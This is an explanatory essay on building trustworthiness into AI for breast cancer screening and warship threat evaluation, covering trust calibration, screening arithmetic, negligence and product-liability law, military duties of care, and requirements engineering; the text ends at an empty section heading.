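# Building trustworthiness into AI from the start in healthcare and defence

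## What trustworthiness means, and the two example systems

Trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that people have good reason to rely on for a stated task under stated conditions. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI did much to popularise the term in 2019, when it published guidelines recommending that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. Trustworthiness is particularly important to hospitals and armed forces because their mistakes can kill people who had no say in the choice of system. Engineers and regulators in both fields often argue that trustworthiness has to be planned from the start, and that safeguards added to a finished product work less well. That claim is hard to test, partly because people use "trustworthy" to mean different things.

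### A screening image and an approaching aircraft

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for X-ray images of the breasts (mammograms). In European programmes, two radiologists usually examine each set of images (double reading). If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman receives an all-clear and is invited again two or three years later. If either does, a third radiologist or a consensus meeting often decides whether to recall her. At the recall appointment, staff take more X-rays or an ultrasound scan and, if doubt remains, a small tissue sample (a biopsy). AI software scores the images for signs of cancer. A programme can use the software to replace one of the two readers, to select higher-scoring images for a second radiologist, or to show radiologists the areas that raised the score. A missed cancer continues to grow, and a false alarm puts a healthy woman through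 a recall and perhaps a biopsy.

On a warship, the chain starts with a radar echo. The combat management system is the software that combines the ship's sensor data, shows the crew what is nearby and helps them direct weapons. It links successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and course. Operators then try to identify the object by checking whether its transponder answers an identification signal, whether it is following an airline route, what its radar is transmitting and what other ships report. The next step is threat evaluation, which means judging which objects are dangerous and how urgently the crew must deal with each. The crew may warn an aircraft by radio. If it keeps approaching, the system can propose a weapon, and the commanding officer, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to fire. AI can help identify objects, rank threats and choose weapons.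 A missile that appears over the horizon a few metres above the sea may leave little more than a minute for all of this, and the crew could lose the ship by deciding too slowly or shoot down an airliner by mistake.

The main task in both jobs is to judge whether an ambiguous signal is dangerous, but people find out about errors in very different ways. A screening programme eventually learns of many of its mistakes through biopsies and interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due. A navy may go years without a real attack to learn from, and an attacker will try to look harmless.

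### Trustworthiness and trust

Computer engineers had a working definition of trustworthiness long before the current interest in AI. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" and judged it essentially equivalent to trustworthiness. Brian Randell, one of the four authors, has also described dependability as service on which people can justifiably place reliance. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree use that wording in their account of European AI law, *Legal Provocations for HCI* (human-computer interaction, 2022).

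On this definition, a system that has never failed may still fall short if nobody can show why it should go on working. Avižienis and colleagues sort engineering methods into two groups. Preventing faults and tolerating those that remain give a system the ability to deliver good service. Removing faults, and forecasting how many are left and what they might do, give people grounds for confidence in that ability. A hospital that buys a screening tool needs both kinds of method. Avižienis and colleagues also offer a more practical test, that failures should be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable. They also point out that parts of dependability, such as availability and safety, can conflict. A threat evaluation system that withholds its advice whenever the data are ambiguous is safer for airliners but less useful to a ship under attack.

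Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is a person's willingness to rely on a system, which may be more or less than the system deserves. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate is full of talk about trust but includes little about trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures record attitudes, which can be badly wrong, as when investors trusted Bernard Madoff and some parents distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concludes that the sensible aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused", not more trust. For that, people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in a form that a non-expert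 can assess. O'Neill thinks many systems of accountability fail to provide evidence in such a form, even when they improve conduct.

There is some evidence that the problem carries over to medical AI. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 adolescents, caregivers, clinicians and developers about software that infers mental and physical states from phones and wearable sensors. Nineteen wanted evidence of accuracy and validation. Twenty-two would trust outputs that agreed with sources they already trusted, and 17 would trust outputs that matched their own beliefs and experience. The interviews mostly concerned possible future use, so the proportions may not hold for radiologists who are using a tool, let alone for naval officers. Still, if a developer judges a product by how much users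 trust it, a poor product could be rated highly.

The better target is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

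Lee and See also want trust to follow differences in capability closely, so getting the average level of trust right is not enough. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, 2025) considers a breast-screening tool trained mainly on older women with low-density breasts, which may therefore do worse on younger women with dense breasts. A radiologist with well-calibrated trust would give the tool's all-clear less weight for a younger woman. She can do that only if the developers have told her about the weakness. Ideally, the software would also warn her when such an image comes up. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the stated conditions in which a system should work and tests have shown that it does.

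### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

How far to trust an alarm also depends on arithmetic that people often get wrong. Suppose an AI system reads the images of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 68 | 496 | 564 |
| All-clear | 12 | 9,424 | 9,436 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

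Sensitivity is the share of cases that a test detects, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 9,424 of 9,920, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 68 of 564, or 12%. A radiologist who hears that the system is "95% accurate on healthy women" and takes each alarm as probable cancer would be wrong about seven times in eight.

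The low figure comes mostly from the rarity of the disease. If prevalence is the share of people examined who have the condition, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If the same software were used in a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, its positive predictive value would rise to 65%. In air defence, hostile tracks are rare. If one track in 2,000 were hostile, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, both higher than the screening tool's, would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one.

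Developers can trade sensitivity against specificity by changing the score at which the software raises an alarm. Goisauf argues that screening needs sensitivity at least as high as that of the average radiologist in a national programme, even if this produces more false positives, because later tests such as biopsies can correct them. Distinguishing small liver tumours from other lesions requires high specificity. A warship's crew can make further checks while time allows, but no later check can correct a false alarm once they have launched a missile. The right setting therefore depends on what happens after the alarm in the clinic or on the ship, and developers cannot determine it from the model alone.

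### Whether software can be trusted at all

Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" itself. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A patient who returns to his doctor of 15 years does trust her. Some theories explain the difference by motive, since the patient believes the doctor wishes him well or takes his interests as her own. Others explain it by obligation, since we trust people to do what they ought to do and blame them if they fail. Software has no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis, so people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible instead. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and prefers the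 term "reliable AI".

Writers on defence have met the same objection and mostly worked around it. *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command by Balis and Paul O'Neill (2022; not the philosopher O'Neill), counts positive expectations of a system's behaviour as trust without assuming that the system has motives. The British Ministry of Defence's directive on the subject, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses the older engineering word "dependable" in its title.

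Hatherley seems right about trust between persons. The engineering definition still holds, because justified reliance never required goodwill. But two items on Onora O'Neill's list, honesty and motivation, can belong only to people and institutions, so the designer has to look for them in the manufacturer that reports its test results and the hospital or navy that decides how to use the product. It therefore makes sense to treat trustworthiness as a property of a system and the organisation behind it, and the designer's job includes recording who is responsible for each decision. This is also a reason to avoid giving medical software a caring manner, which would invite people to rely on goodwill that the software does not have.

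Others go further and deny that trustworthiness is a feature of the tool. Goisauf reports on a two-day workshop in Berlin in 2022 where 14 academics from data science, medicine, law, ethics and neighbouring fields discussed AI in cancer imaging and genomics, with a follow-up questionnaire. The published conclusion is that trustworthiness is a relational process involving people, tools and institutions. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) reaches a similar view from 13 interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives. This is still a minority position. *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of writing on trust in healthcare AI, places 15 of 82 publications in its relational group.

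The evidence for this view is slight. A workshop and 13 interviews can show how specialists think, but not that tools built on this view serve patients better. Much of what the participants described is also trust, in the sense used above, rather than trustworthiness, and even the workshop article accepts at one point that trustworthiness can be a feature of an AI system. The practical point is stronger than the theory. The same software may be worth relying on in a department that has trained its staff and has someone to call when the output looks odd, but not in an overstretched department that has neither. One radiologist told Cano Abadía and Goisauf that radiology departments need their own engineers for this purpose. A designer who accepts the point has to treat training, staffing and workflow as part of the design, and cannot assume that results from one hospital will hold in another.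 Balis and O'Neill make a similar point about armed forces. They think commanders must be able to trust five things (the AI's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the surrounding organisation), and they consider the organisation the hardest.

### By design, or added afterwards

A property is present by design if people planned it from the first requirements and carried it through training, testing and use. Choosing training images that include enough women with dense breasts is an example. A property is added afterwards if people apply it to a system whose purpose, data and model are already fixed. This would usually include attaching a separate program that highlights suspicious areas, or a rule that blocks weapon proposals against tracks on airline routes. The distinction depends less on timing than on what can still be changed. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data three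 years after launch has reopened the design.

The idea has forerunners in security and privacy. Security by design means deciding who may do what with a program and how it should withstand attack before writing it, rather than fixing vulnerabilities as attackers find them. Privacy by design became a legal duty in the European Union through Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which requires organisations to build data protection into their technology and procedures. Urquhart and colleagues saw the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, as continuing this trend by requiring work on data quality, testing, risk management, human oversight and documentation during development.

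The case for starting early usually conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that some properties cannot be added later. If the training images contained almost no dense breasts, changing the alarm threshold later will not supply what the model never learned, and if a combat system kept no record of what it displayed, nobody can reconstruct why an officer fired. A single retrofit that worked as well as the planned version would count against the claim for that property. The second is that late changes take more money and time, which could be true even if every property can eventually be added. Testing this requires figures on spending and delay. Hesketh (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare*, urges policymakers to ensure that trustworthiness is built in from the outset, while many of these technologies are at an early stage. This is a reason to use the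 opportunity, but it does not establish either claim.

The counterargument is that early plans miss things that only use reveals. In their work on dependability, Avižienis and colleagues partly agree. They recognise that a service can meet its specification and still fail because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for, and that such faults may be discovered at any stage of development. A requirements team may not foresee that busy radiologists will start to skim the images that the software has cleared, or that an opponent will fly attack aircraft along an airline route. People also seem to need to use a system before they trust it. The professionals whom Cano Abadía and Goisauf interviewed expected to gain confidence gradually by comparing a tool's results with their own judgment, much as doctors once did with MRI scanners. A plan can allow for such discoveries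 by including early trials with real users and a budget for later changes. But it can also do harm if it commits a hospital or a navy to a wrong guess about how people will work with the system and leaves no money to correct it.

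## Duties of care to patients, service personnel and civilians

A duty of care is a legal or professional obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Such duties give hospitals, manufacturers and armed forces a practical reason to plan early, because a court investigating an accident will ask what they knew and decided long before it happened. The protection varies considerably between groups. A patient whose cancer went undetected can sue the hospital, and in the European Union (EU) she will soon have a stronger claim against the manufacturer of the software involved. A sailor can sometimes sue over poor equipment. The passengers of an airliner that a warship shoots down by mistake have the weakest legal position.

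### Negligence in medicine

A person who sues in negligence must prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person doing the same work. They must also prove that the breach caused harm that would not otherwise have happened, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as physical injury. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, but it is less certain whether software developers do. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 analysis of Australian law, found no established duty between developer and patient. A patient would have to argue by analogy from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty to the consumer.

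Many claims about late diagnosis fail because the patient cannot prove that the delay caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his treatment for lymphoma by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without disease fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three to two because prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. He could have won if the same 17-point fall had been from 60% to 43% and the cancer had then returned.

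English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) when deciding whether a doctor breached the duty. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that the patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. He lost because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Without that condition, doctors could avoid liability by following an outdated custom, while those who adopted a better method early would risk it.

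Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. The UK Supreme Court set out this duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), replacing the Bolam test for what doctors tell patients about risk. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean section and that this was against their interests. The baby was left with severe disabilities. Under the ruling, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The justices refused to reduce the test to a percentage, and said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty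 by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered how far doctors must go in describing alternative treatments. It applied the Bolam test, according to *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. Professional opinion therefore determines which treatments are reasonable, while risks are judged by what matters to the patient.

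### Following or overriding AI advice

Courts have barely begun to apply these tests to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service, had received the first claims in England to name AI as a possible factor. According to the review, clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

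Berz argues that better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow the software. A system that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform a particular one, and few products come with the figures needed to check this. In Berz's view, the duty arises only if using the product is lawful and suitable for the patient, the doctor can see in clinical terms why it gave its answer, and it has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. When these conditions are met, a doctor who overrides the advice needs a reason, such as that the patient is unlike those the tool was designed for.

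The last condition may be too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs because they did well in good trials, even though nobody fully understands how they work. A court applying Bolam would ask whether responsible radiologists rely on the software, and they might reasonably rely on it without an explanation of each result.

Following endorsed advice is legally safer, but it is not a complete defence. Berz thinks a doctor could be negligent for ignoring the limits in the instructions, or for relying on the software with a group of patients for whom nobody had validated it. A screening radiologist has little besides the images to check the result against, so much depends on what the manufacturer has disclosed.

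Berz also applies Montgomery to diagnostic software. A patient may be entitled to know that a tool is known to perform worse in her group, but if nobody has tested it in that group, there may be nothing specific to disclose. On its own, this would reward a manufacturer for not testing its software on women with dense breasts. Possible liability for using an unvalidated tool helps counter that incentive, although it falls on the doctor and the hospital, who did not choose the tests.

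### Liability for defective software

A patient may find it very hard to show that a software company was careless. Under product liability, she only has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products.

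National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, counted three of the 27 member states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve more had draft laws, and several of these expected to pass them in the autumn. Until a country has adopted the directive, people there cannot normally enforce it against a private company. The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU directives and keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987. Whether software on its own counts as a product under that Act is unsettled.

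Under the new directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. For a product meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. One missed cancer would probably not prove that a screening tool is defective, though, because even a tool that works exactly as described will miss some (12 in 80 in the earlier example). The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the tool missed more cancers in women like her than anyone had reason to expect.

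The rules on evidence help her do this. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it will need good records to do so.

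A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect was caused by software updates under its control or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a radiologist's mistake, which removes the temptation to leave a known weakness in the software and rely on a doctor to take the blame.

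The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the Commission to bring it back, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough.

### A state's duty to its own forces

In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and seriously injuring two other soldiers. The claimants said that the Ministry of Defence should have fitted the tanks with devices to identify friendly vehicles and trained crews better to recognise them. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which excludes liability in negligence for what people do during active operations against an enemy. In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court voted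 four to three to let the claims go to trial. It did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent.

Lord Hope, for the majority of the UK Supreme Court, saw no reason to extend the immunity to earlier decisions about training and equipment. At that stage, he wrote, "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment". He expected courts to find a breach more easily in decisions made before deployment than in those made in the field, and warned against imposing unrealistic or excessively burdensome duties. Some of the other claims, about soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers, might have involved choices by local commanders during operations, so the majority left immunity in those claims undecided until a court had heard the evidence.

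The dissenting judges thought the courts unsuited to such disputes. Lord Mance pointed out that the tank claims could not be separated from events on the battlefield, since the claimants themselves alleged that an officer had known where the tanks were and had failed to pass this on. *The judicialisation of war?* (Scorer, 2013) quotes one observer's complaint that the decision effectively destroys combat immunity. That seems exaggerated, because an officer who makes a mistake during an engagement is still protected. But the dissenters had a point about causation, since it is hard to say whether better equipment would have prevented an accident without examining what everyone did at the time.

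A warship's threat evaluation software resembles the identification devices in the tank case. By the same reasoning, choosing its training data and alarm threshold in peacetime could fall within the duty of care, but the commanding officer's decision to fire would not. An urgent software change during a deployment would be harder to classify.

British forces also make named officers and officials, known as duty holders, personally accountable for activities that could kill or injure people. The system grew out of the 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, in which 14 people died. In the Royal Navy, the chain runs from the head of the service to the officer commanding a ship. Each duty holder must reduce risk to life until it is as low as reasonably practicable. The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer must take a precaution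 unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If duty holders cannot bring a risk down to a tolerable level, they must refer it upwards or stop the activity.

AI makes duties of care harder to meet, because a ship's captain cannot inspect a trained model the way an engineer can inspect a pump. The Ministry of Defence's AI directive requires those who own a risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. For AI components with major or higher risks, it also recommends recording why the project chose AI over existing technology. That record would be useful to a later inquiry, because not using AI was one of the available precautions.

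### Constant care for civilians

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes a separate duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm would be excessive. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, and that commanders can be judged only on the information reasonably available to them. The duty binds states and their forces but, unlike a duty of care in negligence, gives injured civilians no general right to sue in national courts.

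Most of the protocol's rules on attacks concern warfare that may affect civilians on land. For other operations at sea or in the air, such as a warship defending itself, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This is usually read as slightly less demanding than doing everything feasible.

Russia and China are party to the protocol, but several other states with large armed forces are not, including the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey. Customary international law, which arises from consistent practice that states regard as binding, still applies to them. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that custom requires constant care and all feasible precautions, including checking targets and cancelling attacks that prove unlawful. The United States criticised the study's methods but accepts that its forces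 must take feasible precautions. The crew of an American warship therefore has to make broadly the same checks as a British crew, though the two governments may disagree about details.

It is less clear whether the duty of constant care applies to designers. Article 57 applies to the conduct of military operations, and a programmer who sets a threshold in peacetime is not conducting one. Legal reviews of new weapons examine some design choices. The design largely determines which precautions will later be feasible. If the combat management system cannot display airline routes, an officer with a minute to decide may have no practical way to check them. A state could then meet its duty during the attack partly because it had bought poor equipment. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission set up by the Dutch foreign ministry, addresses this problem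 by calling for legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stages of development. States have not accepted this recommendation as a legal duty.

### A missed cancer and a mistaken engagement

Suppose a breast screening programme replaces one of its two readers with AI. The software gives a woman with dense breasts a low score, the radiologist also clears her, and she is diagnosed with cancer 14 months later, before her next screening is due. The radiologist owed her a competent reading, but the cancer does not prove a breach, since it may have been invisible or absent at the time. Experts would re-examine the original images, ideally mixed with others and without knowing the outcome. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and has its own duty to run a safe service, which would include checking that the software suits its patients. If anyone knew that the software did worse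 in dense breasts, the woman may also have been entitled to be told. In the EU, the manufacturer owed her a product as safe as she was entitled to expect. She would still have to show, in a claim against any of them, that an earlier diagnosis would probably have spared her some of the harm.

Suppose that during an armed conflict a warship shoots down an airliner after its software ranks the aircraft as the most urgent threat. The state owed the passengers reasonable precautions, and the commanding officer had to check the target as well as time allowed. The navy also owed its own personnel suitable equipment and training. If the aircraft had been a friendly helicopter, the crew's families could rely on that duty in a claim like the one in *Smith*.

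Families of civilians killed in combat may find no court willing to decide their case. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system, but in *Koohi v United States* (1992) an appeals court dismissed the claims against both, holding that American law barred suits over combat of this kind. The United States later paid the families compensation in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability. After such an incident, a military inquiry may be the only body with access to the evidence, which makes it more important that the evidence exists.

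Medical manufacturers already keep many of the records a court would want. For *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues interviewed a software specialist at a medical device regulator and three members of a manufacturer's development team. The manufacturer had to document and risk-assess its design decisions, and the regulator's specialist believed that most of a product's risks come from its "design journey". Hospitals also need their own records. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* (2026) advises clinicians to confirm the algorithm's version and validation status, and to record why they accepted or overrode its advice.

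| What an investigator would ask | Missed cancer | Mistaken engagement |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system meant to handle? | Intended use, including breast density and types of X-ray machine | Operational design domain, including busy civil airspace |
| Did anyone know of the weakness? | Test results by age and density; the risk assessment | Trial results for airliners that were climbing, descending or off course |
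| Who chose the alarm threshold, and why? | A signed decision with the expected numbers of missed cancers and recalls | A signed decision with the expected numbers of missed attacks and false alarms |
| What did the person see? | Software version, score, markings and the order in which they appeared | Time-stamped tracks, rankings, transponder replies and screen displays |
| Why did the person act? | A short note, at least when radiologist and software disagreed | Voice recordings from the operations room |

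The first three rows have to be filled before anyone uses the system. The last two depend on logging, because a radiologist may read dozens of cases an hour and a ship's crew has no time to write notes. Engineers should plan the logging at the same stage. There is also a legal incentive to keep logs, because according to Berz, a court may draw an inference against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control.

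### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody could fairly be blamed, even if the records were perfect. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do. The machine cannot sensibly be blamed either. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer and pointless to punish the machine. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

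One reply is that in negligence it is generally enough to foresee the kind of harm, rather than the exact error, and anyone who deploys a classifier knows that it will sometimes misclassify. A navy that fields one without testing it near airline routes has made an ordinary human mistake. This reply covers careless deployment, but not an accident that happens after everyone has taken reasonable care.

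Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that such accidents are nothing new. Engineers build bridges to an accepted level of risk, and if a bridge meets that level and still collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame. The important question is then who sets the level and whether it is fair to those who bear the risk. Victims can also be compensated without anyone being blamed, as in product liability. I don't think this argument justifies the risk to the airliner's passengers, who neither accepted it nor gained from it.

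Assigning responsibility in advance is a more practical reply. The Ministry of Defence requires human responsibility for its AI systems to be clearly established, with defined means of control. But the named person may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over. Automation bias makes this more likely. If an officer has 40 seconds to decide, one recommendation and no independent information, their responsibility is mainly formal. To make it real, the designers would have to give officers the information and time to disagree with the system, and the navy would have to accept that officers will sometimes be wrong to disagree.

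Machine learning also seems to explain less of the gap than the argument suggests. The *Vincennes* did not carry a learning system, and the families still had no one they could successfully sue. International criminal law offers little more, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake, even a careless one, will rarely qualify. Product liability can narrow the gap for a woman whose cancer was missed, without anyone having to prove fault. Closing it for civilians in war would require states to be willing to pay for more of the harm they cause, or to let courts examine more of their conduct.

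## Setting requirements before the system is built

A requirement states what a system must do, precisely enough for someone to check that the system does it. Engineers on safety-related projects usually develop requirements in a set order. They state the intended use, define the conditions in which the system must work, and list the ways it could cause harm. They then turn each hazard into something they can measure, and decide what should happen when conditions fall outside those they planned for. A court or inquiry would later ask for many of the records this work produces.

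JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, sets the rules for British defence. It applies as soon as a project identifies AI as a possible solution, and older systems should comply as far as possible. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still being developed in November 2024.

The closest medical counterpart is the *FUTURE-AI* guideline (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), whose final version appeared in the *BMJ* in 2025. After seven rounds of voting and discussion, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 practices, which they grouped under fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Agreement on this scale is good evidence of what specialists consider sensible, but it is not evidence of how the practices affect patients. The experts also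 wanted to increase the adoption of medical AI, which depends on trust as well as trustworthiness.

### Intended use and operational design domain

A statement of intended use covers the task, the people affected, the users and how the output is used in a decision. "Detects breast cancer" is too vague. A better statement would be "scores the four standard X-ray images of a woman aged 50 to 70 at routine screening, replacing the second of two readers". That wording excludes women who have found a lump, among whom cancer is far more common. For a warship, the statement might be "ranks air tracks by urgency for the officer in charge of air defence, without proposing weapons". *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, highlights the FUTURE-AI practice of defining the intended use and users' needs, and stresses that hospitals differ in their patients,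 equipment and computer systems.

The next step is to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might restrict automatic driving to motorways in dry weather. For breast screening, the domain would include the models of X-ray machine, the image-processing software, the women's ages and breast densities, and whether any have implants. For threat evaluation, it would include the ship's sensors, the density of civil air traffic, the weather and the amount of radar jamming.

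Performance depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on which conditions are permitted, so JSP 936 requires projects to specify how the training and test data should be distributed. A set of mammograms could include every density category but only a few images of very dense breasts. The ministry also requires measures that keep a system's behaviour within bounds, such as limits on where, when or for which functions the crew may use it. If the armed forces buy a civilian robot, they must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test for any loss of performance.

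The ministry acknowledges that a system will make mistakes even inside its domain. The domain defines where the test results apply, but people also need to know the error rate there.

### From hazards to measurable requirements

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. A team can find hazards by asking, for each output, what would happen if it were wrong, missing, late or misunderstood. The table shows one hazard for each example, with illustrative numbers.

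| | Breast screening | Threat evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives a low score to a cancer in a dense breast | The software ranks an airliner as the most urgent threat |
| Possible causes | Few dense breasts in the training images | A missing transponder reply; a turn towards the ship |
| Possible harm | The radiologist also misses the cancer, which grows until symptoms appear | The officer fires on the airliner |
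| Requirement | Sensitivity in dense breasts no more than 5 percentage points below that of the reader it replaces | No more than 1 airliner track in 10,000 ranked as the top threat; transponder and airline-route data on screen at least 30 seconds before the last chance to fire |
| Test | Images with known outcomes from hospitals that supplied no training data | Recorded civil traffic mixed with simulated attacks |
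| Outside the domain | No score; two radiologists read the images | No rank; the display gives the reason and keeps the sensor data visible |

Reducing one of these hazards can increase the opposite error. Catching more cancers usually means recalling more healthy women, and a combat system that is slow to classify airliners as threats may also be slow to identify an attacker who imitates one. The team has to set limits on both kinds of error together, because otherwise the developers could meet one requirement by ignoring the other.

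Under JSP 936, any new hazard from using AI must be reported to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They may have a better remedy than changing the model. For example, showing airline routes on the officer's display would help even if the classifier never improved.

The 30-second requirement concerns the officer as much as the software. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents six aspects of human control that a NATO research team identified. People need freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. Promising only to "keep a human in control" specifies none of these. Time to decide is the easiest to measure and may be the scarcest on a warship.

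Ethical checklists often stop short of measurable requirements. *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, adapts the ministry's AI principles for a drone that helps medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. One item reads "Ensure high-quality data is used", which two teams could tick off with very different data. Another item is more useful because it requires developers to establish through field testing what counts as success, failure and error.

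Requirements are also harder to trace in machine learning than in ordinary software, where engineers can link a requirement such as "warn the crew when an aircraft comes within 20 miles" to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. No line of code in a trained model makes it recognise cancer in dense tissue. The ministry accepts that this tracing often fails, and instead requires projects to demonstrate that the training method and the data requirements together achieve the purpose of the original requirement. A requirement about dense breasts becomes partly a requirement about which images to collect. If the remaining uncertainty is too great for the application, the project must not use AI.

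### Performance at least equivalent to the existing approach

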